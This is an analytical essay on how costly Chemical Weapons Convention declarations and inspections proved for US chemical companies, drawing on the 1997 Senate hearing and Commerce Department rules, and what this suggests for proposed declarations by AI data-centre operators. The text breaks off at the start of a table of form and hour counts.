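# The compliance burden of Chemical Weapons Convention declarations on chemical companies, and what it implies for declarations by AI companies

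## What the Convention requires of a chemical company

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. Governments signed it in Paris in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. A member state must destroy any chemical weapons it holds and report each year on certain ordinary chemical plants in its territory to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that employs the treaty's inspectors. By 2025, 193 states had ratified the Convention, according to the US Commerce Department's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, a filing in which the department justifies the paperwork it asks of American firms.

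The treaty outlaws a purpose rather than any particular chemical, and many compounds that could go into a weapon also have industrial, agricultural or medical uses. Companies with no connection to weapons therefore have to count certain chemicals, declare them to their government and let inspectors in to check. National laws impose these duties, including Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 and a 1998 Act in the United States. The US Commerce Department issued regulations for the American Act in December 1999, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American system. The quantities that trigger a declaration come from the treaty, while the filing dates given here are the American ones.

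### Which chemicals count, and in what amounts

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and one large residual class, the unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (UDOCs). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to Industry Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2004) explains that the more dangerous a chemical is and the fewer peaceful uses it has, the smaller the amount that triggers a declaration and the more detail the company must provide.

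| Class | Example | A site declares if in a year it exceeds | Due for the past year | Due for the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Saxitoxin | 100 grams produced, all Schedule 1 chemicals together | 28 February | 3 September |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne produced, processed or consumed (far less for three toxic chemicals) | 28 February | 3 September |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes produced | 28 February | 3 September |
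| UDOCs | Acetone | 200 tonnes synthesised, all UDOCs together, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 28 February | None |

Schedule 1 covers weapons agents such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, their final precursors, and two natural poisons, ricin and saxitoxin. An American company may make them only for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals* requires a company that plans to make more than 100 grams a year to give 200 days' notice and supply a technical description and a diagram of the facility. From then on, the company must declare, to the nearest gram, what it made, stored, consumed and transferred, and the precursors it used. Imports and exports of any quantity require 45 days' notice, or 3 days' notice for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use.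 The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) moved the deadline for declaring the coming year's plans from 3 August, the date in older guidance, to September to give these facilities another month. No American industrial facility was declared under Schedule 1 in 2025, so these rules, the strictest in the system, applied to traders in these chemicals but to no manufacturers.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals with a limited commercial market, and its thresholds are complicated to apply. Production, processing (mixing or purifying a chemical without changing it) and consumption (turning it into something else) each count separately, plant by plant. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals* gives the example of thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas. A plant that makes 800 kilograms in a year and consumes 300 does not have to declare, because neither figure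 passes one tonne. A plant that makes 800 kilograms of the pure chemical and another 300 kilograms of it in a mixture of 32 per cent strength has produced 1,100 kilograms and must declare. At 25 per cent strength the mixture would not count, because precursors on this list count only at 30 per cent or more. The list's three toxic chemicals count from 10 per cent and have lower thresholds of 1 kilogram for the incapacitating agent BZ and 100 kilograms each for PFIB and amiton.

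A Schedule 2 site must also file a declaration for the latest year if any of its plants passed the threshold in any of the last three years, even if the quantity to report is zero. This lets the OPCW follow trends. The declaration covers each plant's location, owner, main activities and capacity for making the chemical, as well as the quantity, to the nearest 10 kilograms for most Schedule 2 chemicals, and the purpose.

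Companies have to declare only their production of Schedule 3 chemicals. A typical example is phosgene, an early chemical weapon that industry now makes in bulk. Each site reports its output in broad bands, of which the lowest is 30 to 200 tonnes and the highest starts at 100,000 tonnes. American rules exempt mixtures that contain less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical. A firm that decides during the year to start a Schedule 2 or 3 activity it had not forecast may have to tell BIS 15 days before it starts.

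The UDOC class covers nearly every other carbon compound that has a definite chemical name, and most American declarations fall in it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemicals (UDOCs)* lists acetone as an example. The chemicals themselves are of little concern, but the OPCW is interested in the equipment because a versatile organic chemistry plant could switch to making something else. The declaration therefore requires little detail: the site's location, owner and main activities, product group codes, roughly how many plants make UDOCs, and a production range such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Sites that make phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine compounds above 30 tonnes give the exact number of plants making them and a production range for each plant. The UDOC form is two pages long and requires no forecast, and a site where nothing has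 changed since last year may send a one-page certificate saying so.

The UDOC rules exempt several large industries. They don't cover oil-refining products, polymers, food ingredients, or anything made by a biological process. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives are also exempt. Because only chemical synthesis counts, a company has to declare acetone if it synthesises more than 200 tonnes of it for sale, but not if it makes it by fermentation.

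### From the plant to The Hague

Suppose an American plant site makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026. It should have declared the planned production by 3 September 2025. It must declare its actual production by 28 February 2027, on paper or through BIS's web portal, and keep the supporting records for five years. BIS staff check the form for completeness and accuracy, compile it with those of other firms, and send the compilation to the State Department. The State Department is the US National Authority, the office each member state must have for dealing with the OPCW. It adds declarations from the Defense Department and other agencies and sends them all to the OPCW in The Hague. Britain has one fewer step because the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero both collects the declarations and acts as the National Authority.

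The OPCW receives the site's own figures, which the US government marks "protected", the second highest of four grades of sensitivity. A firm that only imports or exports scheduled chemicals files a report instead of a declaration. BIS adds these reports together and removes the company's details before anything leaves the country. A report cannot lead to a routine inspection.

A company has 15 days to send a correction if the product group, number of plants or production range of a UDOC site changes after filing, and 30 days if the contact person or owner changes. In 2004 the penalty for wilfully failing to file or to keep records was a fine of up to $5,000 per violation, a year in prison, or both.

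### Who gets inspected

A routine inspection is a visit to check a declaration and implies no suspicion. Many sites that must declare are too small to receive one, because outside Schedule 1 the inspection threshold is usually several times the declaration threshold. The notice periods and time limits below come from *Notification, duration and frequency of inspections* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

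| Class | Open to inspection above | Notice of a routine inspection | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | The declaration threshold | 24 hours before inspectors reach the country | No limit in the treaty |
| Schedule 2 | Ten times the declaration threshold | 48 hours before they reach the site | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours |
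| UDOCs | 200 tonnes in total | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours |

An inspection takes more of a company's time than these limits suggest. They exclude the opening briefing and the discussion of findings, and inspectors may take up to another 24 hours to write their report, according to the British government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In the Commerce Department's experience, a Schedule 2 inspection may last four or five days, and an inspection at a UDOC site typically lasts two.

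The thiodiglycol plant, at 12 tonnes, is over the 10-tonne Schedule 2 threshold for inspection. When the OPCW picks it, the State Department has about six hours to send the company written notice. BIS asks whether the company consents and, if it hears nothing within four hours, seeks a warrant. BIS can also send an advance team to help the site prepare, free of charge. The inspectors, usually two to four of them according to the British guide, arrive with a government escort, which in the United States must include an FBI agent to guard against industrial espionage. The company gives a briefing of at most three hours and usually shows the inspectors round. They then look over the plant, compare its records with the declaration, and check for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They may also take samples. Within 90 days of the visit, an American company must report to BIS what the inspection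 cost it, which is why figures from firms exist.

How often a site is inspected depends on its class. No Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or UDOC site may receive more than two inspections in a calendar year, and the United States as a whole may receive no more than 20 a year at Schedule 3 and UDOC sites combined. Inspectors visit any one site much less often than the limit allows. The OPCW selects sites by algorithm, based on the risk it sees in the declaration and the date of the last visit. British Schedule 1 sites have been inspected every two to three years on average, and Schedule 2 sites every three to four. The guide gives no estimate for Schedule 3 or UDOC sites.

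The treaty also lets one state demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another, whether or not the site has been declared, with 12 hours' notice and for up to 84 hours. According to the British guide, no state has ever requested one, so in practice companies' costs have come from declarations and routine visits.

### What counts as a burden

Arguments about this burden tend to confuse staff time with money spent, and one-time expenses with recurring ones. Staff time is the hours employees spend working out whether a rule applies, gathering production data, filling in forms and accompanying inspectors. The US government estimates these "burden hours" in advance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Firms also spend money on lawyers, record systems and preparations for inspections. A firm's bill for an inspection usually includes the wages of the employees who hosted it, so adding that bill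 to the burden hours for the same inspection counts their time twice. In 2004, BIS assumed that firms would incur much of the expense of keeping records only once, when they set up their procedures.

Lost production is a less visible cost, since a plant may slow or stop a line while inspectors are present. BIS invites companies to list the cost of a shutdown separately in their reports. The *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* also notes that people at an inspected firm, particularly a small one, lose time they could have spent on profitable work, but it does not try to quantify this indirect loss.

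The last burden is the risk of exposing secrets. American law protects confidential business information, which includes prices, research data, chemical structures and plant designs. A competitor might learn a good deal from the order in which a plant feeds its reactor, or from a small change of temperature at one step. Most firms may never lose anything, but a single leak could cost one of them more than decades of form-filling. Unlike the other burdens, this is a risk, which a count of hours doesn't measure. In 2004, BIS named the disclosure of such information and the direct financial cost as American industry's two largest concerns about the Convention.

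The same question now arises for artificial intelligence because several authors have proposed declared data centres on the Convention's model. The operator of a large computing site would replace the chemical company, and some measure of computing power would replace tonnes. The chips that train a dangerous system also do ordinary commercial work, so governments would again be checking private firms that have mostly done nothing wrong and that have secrets to protect. Chemical companies have been subject to such a system since the late 1990s, and their experience gives some indication of the burden it might place on companies that build and host AI.

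## The case that the burden would be heavy

Before any American company had filed a declaration, opponents of the Convention predicted that compliance would be expensive. They made most of their specific predictions in April 1997, when the US Senate was deciding whether to ratify the treaty before it entered into force at the end of the month. On 15 April, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the treaty's effects on American business. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, opposed ratification, and most of the witnesses shared at least some of his doubts. The hearing transcript, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), contains the opponents' most detailed figures. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26.

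### What opponents expected companies to pay

Earlier criticism contained few numbers. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Rebarber wrote that inspections would "undoubtedly" impose heavy additional costs on chemical companies. Rebarber forecast that the OPCW would cost at least $500 million a year to run, but governments pay that expense. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) warned of "large, uncompensated annual costs" at as many as 8,000 companies. Neither paper estimated the cost to a single company.

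At the hearing, Helms, two witnesses and two companies that had sent letters put amounts on these costs. All the figures date from 1997.

| Who made or reported the forecast | What it covers | Amount | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Kearns, US Business and Industrial Council | One inspection | $10,000 to $500,000 | None |
| Robert Roten, Sterling Chemicals | Preparing for and completing one inspection | At least $200,000 to $300,000 | The company's own projection |
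| Ralph Johnson, Dixie Chemical | One inspection | Up to about $50,000 | Inspections by the US Environmental Protection Agency |
| Paul Eisman, Ultramar Diamond Shamrock | A year's reporting for three refineries | Up to $500,000 | A "cursory review" of the treaty |
| Jesse Helms | Reporting by one company | $1,500 to $2,000 at two small UDOC producers, up to $250,000 at a large diversified firm | Companies' reviews of the Commerce Department's draft rules and instructions |

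Kearns's range is the widest and the hardest to check. He represented more than 1,000 mostly family-owned companies, many of them manufacturers outside the chemical industry. The bottom of his range matches an estimate of $10,000 to $50,000 per visit that Eisman attributed to Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The top matches the upper end of Kathleen Bailey's estimate of what the Defense Department would spend to prepare each of its facilities. Bailey worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Kearns did not say whether he used either number. He also spoke of inspections lasting 84 hours, which is the limit for a challenge inspection, so his upper figure may not describe a routine visit to a commercial plant.

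Sterling's forecast carries more weight because it came from a chemical manufacturer that had considered its own sites. It left out the cost of taking duplicate samples and checking the plant's instruments. Bailey mentioned a further expense of about $15,000 per inspection. If inspectors analysed samples on site, she said, a cautious company would have to buy and keep the instrument parts that had touched the samples, so that nobody could study the residue later. But Roten gave no breakdown of his $200,000 to $300,000, and a company might need to do much of the preparation only once. A company can also expect a large bill and still think the treaty worth having. Sterling did not ask the Senate to reject it, and the company's vice chairman had just signed a letter from the Chemical Manufacturers Association in favour of ratification.

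Johnson was the most careful of the witnesses. Dixie Chemical employed about 200 people in Texas and made no scheduled chemicals, but it would have to declare its plant as a UDOC site. He told the committee that the declaration would take some extra time and was "not unduly burdensome". His $50,000 estimate was for an inspection, and he called it neither a perfect number nor a total guess. It at least drew on the company's experience with environmental inspections, though the comparison is loose because those inspectors look for different things. He worried less about this cost than about losing trade secrets.

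None of these witnesses multiplied the cost of an inspection by the chance of having one. Their figures are therefore for a bad year at an inspected site, and are a poor guide to what an average declared site would pay annually. Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher and former presidential candidate who testified first, conceded that companies could cope with routine inspections. He was more worried about challenge inspections, which he called uncharted territory.

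### The work behind a short form

The strongest argument about reporting was that a company might have to do a lot of work before it could fill in the form. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* cited a Commerce Department estimate of 2.9 to 9 hours for the paperwork, but said the total cost of inspections, forms and lost data could be "enormous". Kearns explained how both might be true. He accepted that completing the form might take only two and a half hours, but a manufacturer would first have to find out whether any covered chemical entered its process, including any a supplier had added earlier, and this could take "hundreds of hours, perhaps". He expected fines of up to $50,000, enough to put some of his members out of business, so they would not dare to rush the search. Congress had not yet passed the law that would set the penalties.

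Roten wrote that Sterling had cut staff to stay competitive and could not comply with its existing budget and headcount. Eisman likewise said his refineries could not manage the reporting with their current employees. A large corporation may already have a department for such duties, but a smaller one must hire a specialist or take an engineer away from production. Forbes added that any record a company keeps only for an inspector costs money and discourages activity.

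If the search costs roughly the same at every company, it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, had made a similar point to the committee a week earlier. But Helms's own figures suggest that reporting costs rose with the size and variety of a business. The two small UDOC producers expected to spend $2,000 at most, while the large diversified company expected to spend up to $250,000. The small producers might still have paid more in proportion to their sales, but Helms did not say what their sales were.

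The same figures are hard to reconcile with Kearns's "hundreds of hours". If two hundred hours of work cost $2,000, the rate would be only $10 an hour. However, his members may have faced a harder search, because a car-parts manufacturer may not know the composition of everything it buys, whereas a firm that makes organic chemicals knows what it makes.

Much of the search would also happen only once. After the Senate vote, the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro told its clients to expect the first declaration to be the most expensive and later ones to be relatively simple, in an advisory republished as FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The firm also warned of spending on training and on preparing sites for inspection. A law firm that hopes to sell advice on a new regulation has little reason to play down its cost, yet this one ranked compliance costs among the "less serious issues",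 behind the loss of confidential information.

### How many companies would pay

Helms told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps as many as 8,000. By then the government's estimate had fallen to about 2,000, and Helms suspected officials of lowering it to calm the Senate. He listed earlier estimates of more than 11,200 facilities in 1993, 6,300 in October 1994 and 3,000 in May 1996.

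Helms had some evidence for this suspicion. According to his reading of a government database, officials had no new information from 5,583 of the facilities they had once thought might be covered, and only 668 had acknowledged that they would have duties under the treaty. He argued that companies were not shown to be exempt just because they had not answered a survey. Officials replied that further analysis had found many companies below the thresholds and that new exemptions would remove whole industries. Not every opponent used the higher counts; *Senate Should Reject the Chemical Weapons Convention* cited an official figure of 2,175 companies.

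The largest estimate for business as a whole appears in the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, another undated paper with the same main title as Rebarber's. It estimated that the treaty might cover over 7,700 facilities and cost business up to $200 million a year directly, or about $26,000 per facility, with indirect costs that could run into billions. But the $200 million is weak evidence of what companies alone would have spent, because other opponents used the same figure for different things. Forbes described it as the yearly cost to taxpayers of an international bureaucracy, and the National Center for Public Policy Research as the most the United States would pay for the treaty in a year. Kearns said that companies and taxpayers together would pay $50 million to $200 million.

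### Not knowing whether the rules apply

A company can also lose money while it waits to learn whether it has to declare. Wayne Spears owned a California firm with 1,100 employees that made plastic pipe fittings. He planned to add half a million square feet of manufacturing space, which would have created 200 to 300 jobs. His plants used acetone and vinyl ester resins, and he told senators that he did not know what he would have to report. He said he would not build until he knew how the treaty would affect him.

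If other owners reasoned as Spears did, the treaty would have reduced investment before any company filed a declaration, including at companies that had nothing to declare. Spears's pipe company was probably one of these, since he mentioned using acetone but not synthesising it. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat and a supporter of the treaty, said after Spears had left that the company was "not even in the game".

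That answer dealt with reporting and routine inspections, but Spears also feared challenge inspections, surprise visits by foreigners who might copy his methods. No ruling on acetone could have protected him from those. However, he was describing what he intended to do, and he was a committed opponent of the treaty who said he had written more than 10,000 letters against it. His testimony shows that an owner could be uncertain enough to threaten a delay, but not how much investment American firms actually postponed.

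Other sources confirm that the confusion was common. *CWC Industry Outreach III* (Burck and Snyder, 1995) collects the scripts of seminars that the government held for industry in six cities. One speaker's script described companies as "typically surprised" to learn that a weapons treaty applied to them. Even professional advisers disagreed with officials about the treaty's reach. The FindLaw advisory put the number of American firms above the Schedule 3 threshold at about 1,000, while Biden had told the hearing that about 100 facilities would face Schedule 3 requirements. The advisory also listed ballpoint pen makers among the affected companies, because some ink solvents can be used to make mustard gas. Companies had to wait more than two and a half years after the Senate vote for the Commerce Department's regulations.

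Johnson asked whether the yearly cap of 20 routine inspections at American Schedule 3 and UDOC sites could rise later. Biden wrote to him in May 1997 that member states could in theory raise it, though he thought this highly unlikely and said the US government would strongly oppose it. A company could reasonably plan on few inspections, but it had no guarantee that the cap would stay the same.

### The refinery letter

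Ultramar Diamond Shamrock's forecast shows how a company could reach a large figure by misreading the rules. Eisman, the company's senior vice president for refining, sent the committee a letter that Bailey read aloud. He estimated that reporting could cost as much as $500,000 a year at three American refineries, or about $167,000 each, and expected motorists to pay for it in higher fuel prices. He named seven chemicals the company would have to report "at a minimum": chlorine, sulphur, hydrogen, hydrogen chloride, sulphuric acid, ammonia and sodium hydroxide.

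None of the seven chemicals is on the Convention's schedules. Chlorine is not listed, even though armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. Schedule 3 lists two compounds of sulphur and chlorine, but not sulphur itself.

The seven cannot be UDOCs either, because an organic chemical must contain carbon. Chlorine, sulphur and hydrogen are themselves elements, and hydrogen chloride, ammonia, sulphuric acid and sodium hydroxide contain no carbon. The special 30-tonne threshold for sulphur applies only to organic chemicals that contain it.

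The refinery exemption leads to the same result. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for industry's part in the treaty, told the hearing that the exemption covered plants refining crude oil that contains sulphur. Eisman's list contained nothing to declare even without this exemption, which he may not have felt able to rely on because member states were not due to approve the last of the exemptions until 6 May.

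Eisman also feared a rule requiring five days' notice of changes to a process. He wrote that a new type of crude oil or a broken machine could put a refinery in violation and expose it to a $5,000 fine. But the duty to give advance notice applies to scheduled chemicals, and he had not named any.

The $500,000 estimate for reporting those seven chemicals therefore falls to zero. A refinery might still have had to file a UDOC declaration if it also synthesised enough of a non-exempt organic chemical. Eisman mentioned no such chemical, and the two small UDOC producers that Helms cited expected to spend $2,000 at most. A refinery with nothing to declare would not receive routine inspections either, so the $10,000 to $50,000 per visit that Eisman wanted to add would not apply.

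The remaining burden is the work of finding out whether the rules apply. Eisman admitted that his company did not thoroughly understand the treaty, and the treaty's defenders could get the details wrong too. Biden had opened the hearing by listing oil refineries among the exempt industries, but when he answered the letter, he said the company would come under the inspection rules if it produced enough of the chemicals on Eisman's list. In fact, none of those chemicals counts in any quantity. A refinery would have needed someone to read the rules properly, which would probably have taken a lawyer or an engineer a few days, and most of that work would have been needed only once.

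## The case that the burden would be light

The treaty's main supporter in American industry was the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), a trade group of 192 companies. Its president, Frederick Webber, and William Reinsch of the Commerce Department testified in April 1997 at the same hearing as the opponents. They argued that most companies would only have to fill in a short form, and that American exporters would lose sales if the United States stayed out of the treaty. After the Senate vote, the Commerce Department wrote rules that reduced what companies had to declare.

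### The industry's own verdict

Webber told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the CMA had worked on the treaty with Republican and Democratic administrations for close to 20 years, and had helped develop the procedures for record-keeping and inspection. He said the industry had put those procedures through "live-fire tests over and over again", and had also tried out the declaration forms and found the requirements "reasonable and manageable". The CMA's board had just told Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, that the treaty's benefits "far outweigh the costs", in a letter signed by executives of Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and more than 30 other companies.

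Neither Webber nor the letter gave a figure for those costs. Webber did not tell the senators how many trial inspections the industry had held, how long they took or what the companies spent on them. Senator Jon Kyl, who opposed the treaty, said in the Congressional Record on 1 May 1997 that the CMA had not worked out what compliance would cost its members. The association's judgment deserves more weight than a guess because it came from companies that had tried the procedures, but nobody could compare it with the opponents' dollar figures.

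Helms objected that the CMA spoke for only about 190 companies out of the thousands he expected the treaty to affect. Webber replied that a third of his members were small businesses, by which he meant companies with sales below $100 million a year. Kyl acknowledged that CMA members made about 90 per cent of American chemicals. Webber also said that only about 200 facilities would have to both report and accept routine inspections, and that most of them belonged to CMA members. If he was right, the companies with the heaviest duties were mostly in the group that supported the treaty.

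The CMA was a weaker guide to the burden on the many smaller producers outside it, which would have less to report but also fewer people to do the reporting. Supporters could point to the National Federation of Independent Business, a lobby for small firms. The White House leaflet *Business backs the CWC* quotes the federation's vice president, Dan Danner, as saying that "our members are not going to be impacted". Danner meant that his members would have no duties under the treaty, so his statement is little evidence of the cost to a small chemical company that did have to declare.

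### Three pages for most sites

Reinsch brought a copy of the UDOC form to the hearing. The first page had spaces for the company's name and address and the type of declaration. The second had spaces for the site's location and a contact person, and the third, only half full, had boxes for the production level. The form did not require companies to name the chemicals the site made. Reinsch said that over 90 per cent of the roughly 2,000 sites expected to declare were in the UDOC class.

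About 140 firms handled scheduled chemicals and would have more to fill in. Reinsch said that most were larger companies and CMA members, which had probably collected much of the information for other purposes. This was optimistic. The Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) cited two government studies in its *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999) which found that existing reports could not supply what the treaty required. Environmental rules did not cover all the same chemicals, applied to manufacturers but not to companies that processed or consumed chemicals, and gave companies longer to report. One of the studies also found that the treaty's data differed from what companies collected for their own management. A large firm might have had most of the raw numbers but would still have had to rework them.

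The Commerce Department also promised to help companies with the forms and to issue a ruling if they did not know whether a chemical counted. In his prepared statement, published by the Bureau of Export Administration, Reinsch said he did not believe firms would have to hire outside consultants. But a construction company in Tucson had told Kyl that it would need a consultant or a chemist to be sure it had none of the chemicals. Such a company could get a ruling on whether a named chemical was on the schedules, but not on what was in the products it bought. However, a builder that used only ordinary industrial materials would probably have had nothing to declare, and might have been able to confirm that with a phone call.

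Supporters did not offer their own estimate of what companies would pay. Two days after the hearing, the Senate's Republican Policy Committee (RPC) summarised both sides in *Important Questions Remain* (1997). According to the summary, supporters thought that companies' estimates could be misleading because they were based on too little data. One of the forecasts that Kyl collected supports this view. A Phoenix company expected to spend $70,000 a year (1997) on reporting, and complained that it could not trace its use of industrial chemicals back to 1946. The treaty uses that date for a different requirement. Bowman's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), a Congressional Research Service briefing, lists it as the starting point for governments' declarations of past transfers of chemical weapons and the equipment to make them.

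Supporters suggested estimating the cost of inspections from the average cost of a visit by American safety or environmental inspectors. Ralph Johnson had already based his forecast on environmental inspections, and it was as high as $50,000 (1997).

The supporters' better argument was that few companies would ever have to pay for an inspection. Joseph Biden compared Johnson's chances of one to winning the lottery. Reinsch expected about 40 routine inspections a year at American commercial sites, and none at UDOC sites for the first three years. After that, the treaty would cap inspections at 20 a year across Schedule 3 and UDOC sites. The government put the number of these sites at some 1,900 at the time, so the average site would have about a 1 per cent chance of inspection each year. At Johnson's upper figure, the expected cost would be roughly $500 a year per site, although a company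 that was inspected would pay the full amount.

### The price of staying out

Supporters also argued that rejecting the treaty would hurt American companies. Members must restrict their trade with non-members, partly to give other countries a reason to join. The Commerce Department's rule in the Federal Register (1999) lists the restrictions. A member may not export Schedule 1 chemicals to a non-member, and it must obtain a certificate of final use before exporting Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals there. After 28 April 2000, it may not buy Schedule 2 chemicals from a non-member or sell them to one. If the United States had stayed out of the treaty, these rules would have restricted its trade in these chemicals with most of its main customers.

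The CMA's estimate of the loss changed several times. In September 1996 it said that the Schedule 2 ban would put $600 million a year in exports at risk. By February 1997, according to Kyl, Webber was describing the $600 million as exports and imports combined, with exports making up $281 million. A letter to Kyl on 10 March lowered the export figure to at most $227 million. At the April hearing Webber corrected the record and said he stood by $500 million to $600 million for exports and imports combined. The White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention was less careful, describing the $600 million simply as "sales" in an undated leaflet, *Real deadline, real consequences*.

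Kyl said the CMA had started from government trade statistics and adjusted them with estimates of growth in American trade and the world economy. It did not ask its members what they bought and sold because, it said, they regarded the data as confidential. More than half of the export figure came from one chemical, amiton, a pesticide ingredient. Kyl said that the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada had all banned its use, and that much of the trade went to African countries, many of which had not signed the treaty and so would not have had to stop buying. More than half of the import figure, which was at most $426 million, came from one group of chemicals that may have included some the treaty did not restrict.

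Even the full $227 million was only about 0.38 per cent of American chemical exports, which were then worth about $60 billion a year. The ban was also three years away, so the Senate could have rejected the treaty in 1997 and the United States could still have joined before most of the loss began. Webber replied that the Schedule 2 trade might be the "tip of the iceberg". Germany had announced new restrictions on chemical trade with non-members from 29 April 1997, and he feared that other countries would use the treaty as an excuse to put up barriers against the industry's exports, though he could not say how large those barriers would be.

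The trade argument would still hold if only $100 million of exports, rather than $600 million, had been at risk. A profit of 2.5 per cent on those sales would equal the Bureau of Export Administration's 1999 estimate of the yearly cost of declarations and inspections to all of American industry, about $2.5 million. But the gain went to firms that traded in Schedule 2 chemicals, while most of the firms that had to declare made only UDOCs, which the ban did not affect.

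The CMA's support shows that it thought the treaty was worth the cost, but not that the cost was small. The Heritage Foundation suggested that the association wanted the treaty because it hoped to sell more chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber called such accusations shameful and said that the industry had long supported strict export controls, but he acknowledged that his members wanted to protect their existing trade. A company might accept a considerable burden to avoid losing exports.

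### How the government narrowed the duty

The Commerce Department could not change the treaty's thresholds, but it could decide how to apply them where the text was unclear. Its Bureau of Export Administration said it chose the reading that gave companies the least to declare, which also reduced their chances of an inspection and protected their confidential business information. It illustrated this with PFIB, a toxic Schedule 2 chemical with a threshold of 100 kilograms a year. Each of the three imaginary sites below has three plants.

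| Site | PFIB made at each plant | Total made at the site | Production the site declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90, 30 and 10 kg | 130 kg | None |
| Y | 50, 30 and 10 kg | 90 kg | None |
| Z | 110, 30 and 10 kg | 150 kg | 110 kg |

Site X makes more than 100 kilograms in total, but the Bureau decided that at least one plant had to pass the threshold by itself. None does, so the site declares nothing.

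Site Y's largest plant makes 50 kilograms of PFIB, processes 50 and consumes 50, a total of 150. The Bureau compared each activity with the threshold separately, so this site does not declare either. That seems sensible, because a plant may make a batch and then consume it, and adding the two amounts would count the same chemical twice.

Site Z has to declare because one of its plants makes 110 kilograms, and it reports only that amount. It leaves out the 40 kilograms from the other two plants and the amounts the largest plant processed and consumed, because these are all below the threshold.

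Under the treaty, each government must also report a national total for every Schedule 2 chemical. The Bureau decided to add up only what sites had declared, rather than ask every small producer for its figures. In this example, the three sites make 370 kilograms of PFIB between them, but the government reports a production total of 110 kilograms to the OPCW.

The Bureau's readings were defensible. The treaty refers to sites with "one or more" plants above the threshold, which fits a plant-by-plant test at least as well as a test of the whole site. But the readings save companies work by giving the OPCW less information. A site with three plants that each made 90 kilograms a year would make 270 kilograms in total, nearly three times the threshold, and declare none of it. The Bureau said it did not know how many companies its readings excused.

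### Mixtures and by-products

Many companies handle scheduled chemicals only as ingredients in something else, so the rule on mixtures decides whether they have to declare. In 1999 the OPCW had not settled how concentrated a chemical in a mixture had to be before it must be declared, and countries set their own limits. Congress had already forbidden the government to require declarations for mixtures with less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical. Before senators voted, Biden had told them that the proposed limit for Schedule 3 was 30 per cent, which was far less generous to companies.

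In its draft rules of July 1999, the Commerce Department used the 10 per cent limit for most activities with Schedule 2 chemicals and 30 per cent for processing. After public comments, it raised the limit to 30 per cent for all activities. A company that made a mixture containing 20 per cent of a Schedule 2 precursor would have had to count the precursor under the draft rules but not under the final ones. The department argued that such weak mixtures posed little danger because extracting the precursor was impractical, and that the main American trading partners already used the same limit. American rules have since returned to 10 per cent for PFIB and the other two toxic chemicals on Schedule 2.

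Companies took the details seriously even when they supported the treaty. Dow's chief executive had signed the CMA's letter, and *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* lists 88 pages of comments from Dow on the draft.

Other exemptions covered trace amounts and waste. The Bureau let companies ignore Schedule 1 chemicals that appear as unavoidable impurities below 0.5 per cent of a mixture. Congress exempted UDOCs that form by accident and leave with a plant's waste, mainly to spare paper manufacturers. According to Bowman, critics thought this exemption was too broad and feared it would keep inspectors from using an effective, unintrusive way of taking samples.

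In 1999 the Bureau estimated that reporting would take 2,201 respondents a total of 11,656 hours in the first year. It did not lower this estimate when it widened the exemptions, because it expected a new requirement to report changes of plan to offset the saving. The estimate covers only companies that had something to file, so it leaves out any time other companies spent studying the rules before finding that their mixtures were too weak or their plants too small to report.

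## How many US firms declare and how many hours it takes

In 1999, the Bureau of Export Administration forecast that 1,911 American companies would declare UDOCs. For that year, 650 plant sites declared them, about a third of the forecast, and the count then fell every year to 554 for 2005. These counts come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Regulations and Handbook and Forms*, a request made after July 2006 to add a new form. The number of companies was probably lower still, because a company can own several plant sites.

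Even the estimate of about 2,000 sites, which Helms had attacked in 1997 as too low, was far too high.

BIS does not explain the gap. The exemptions are one likely reason. The Bureau of Export Administration, which took its forecast from the State Department, believed that the exemptions would excuse a substantial number of UDOC producers but did not know how many. Some companies that should have declared may also have failed to do so, in which case the low count would partly reflect poor compliance rather than a light burden.

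### What the published totals include

BIS needs permission from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork, to keep collecting declarations. One approval ran from April 2016 to April 2019. Each time it asks for permission, BIS publishes a count of the forms it has received and an estimate of the hours they took to complete.

| Year of the count | Forms received | Declaration hours | Inspection hours | Total hours |
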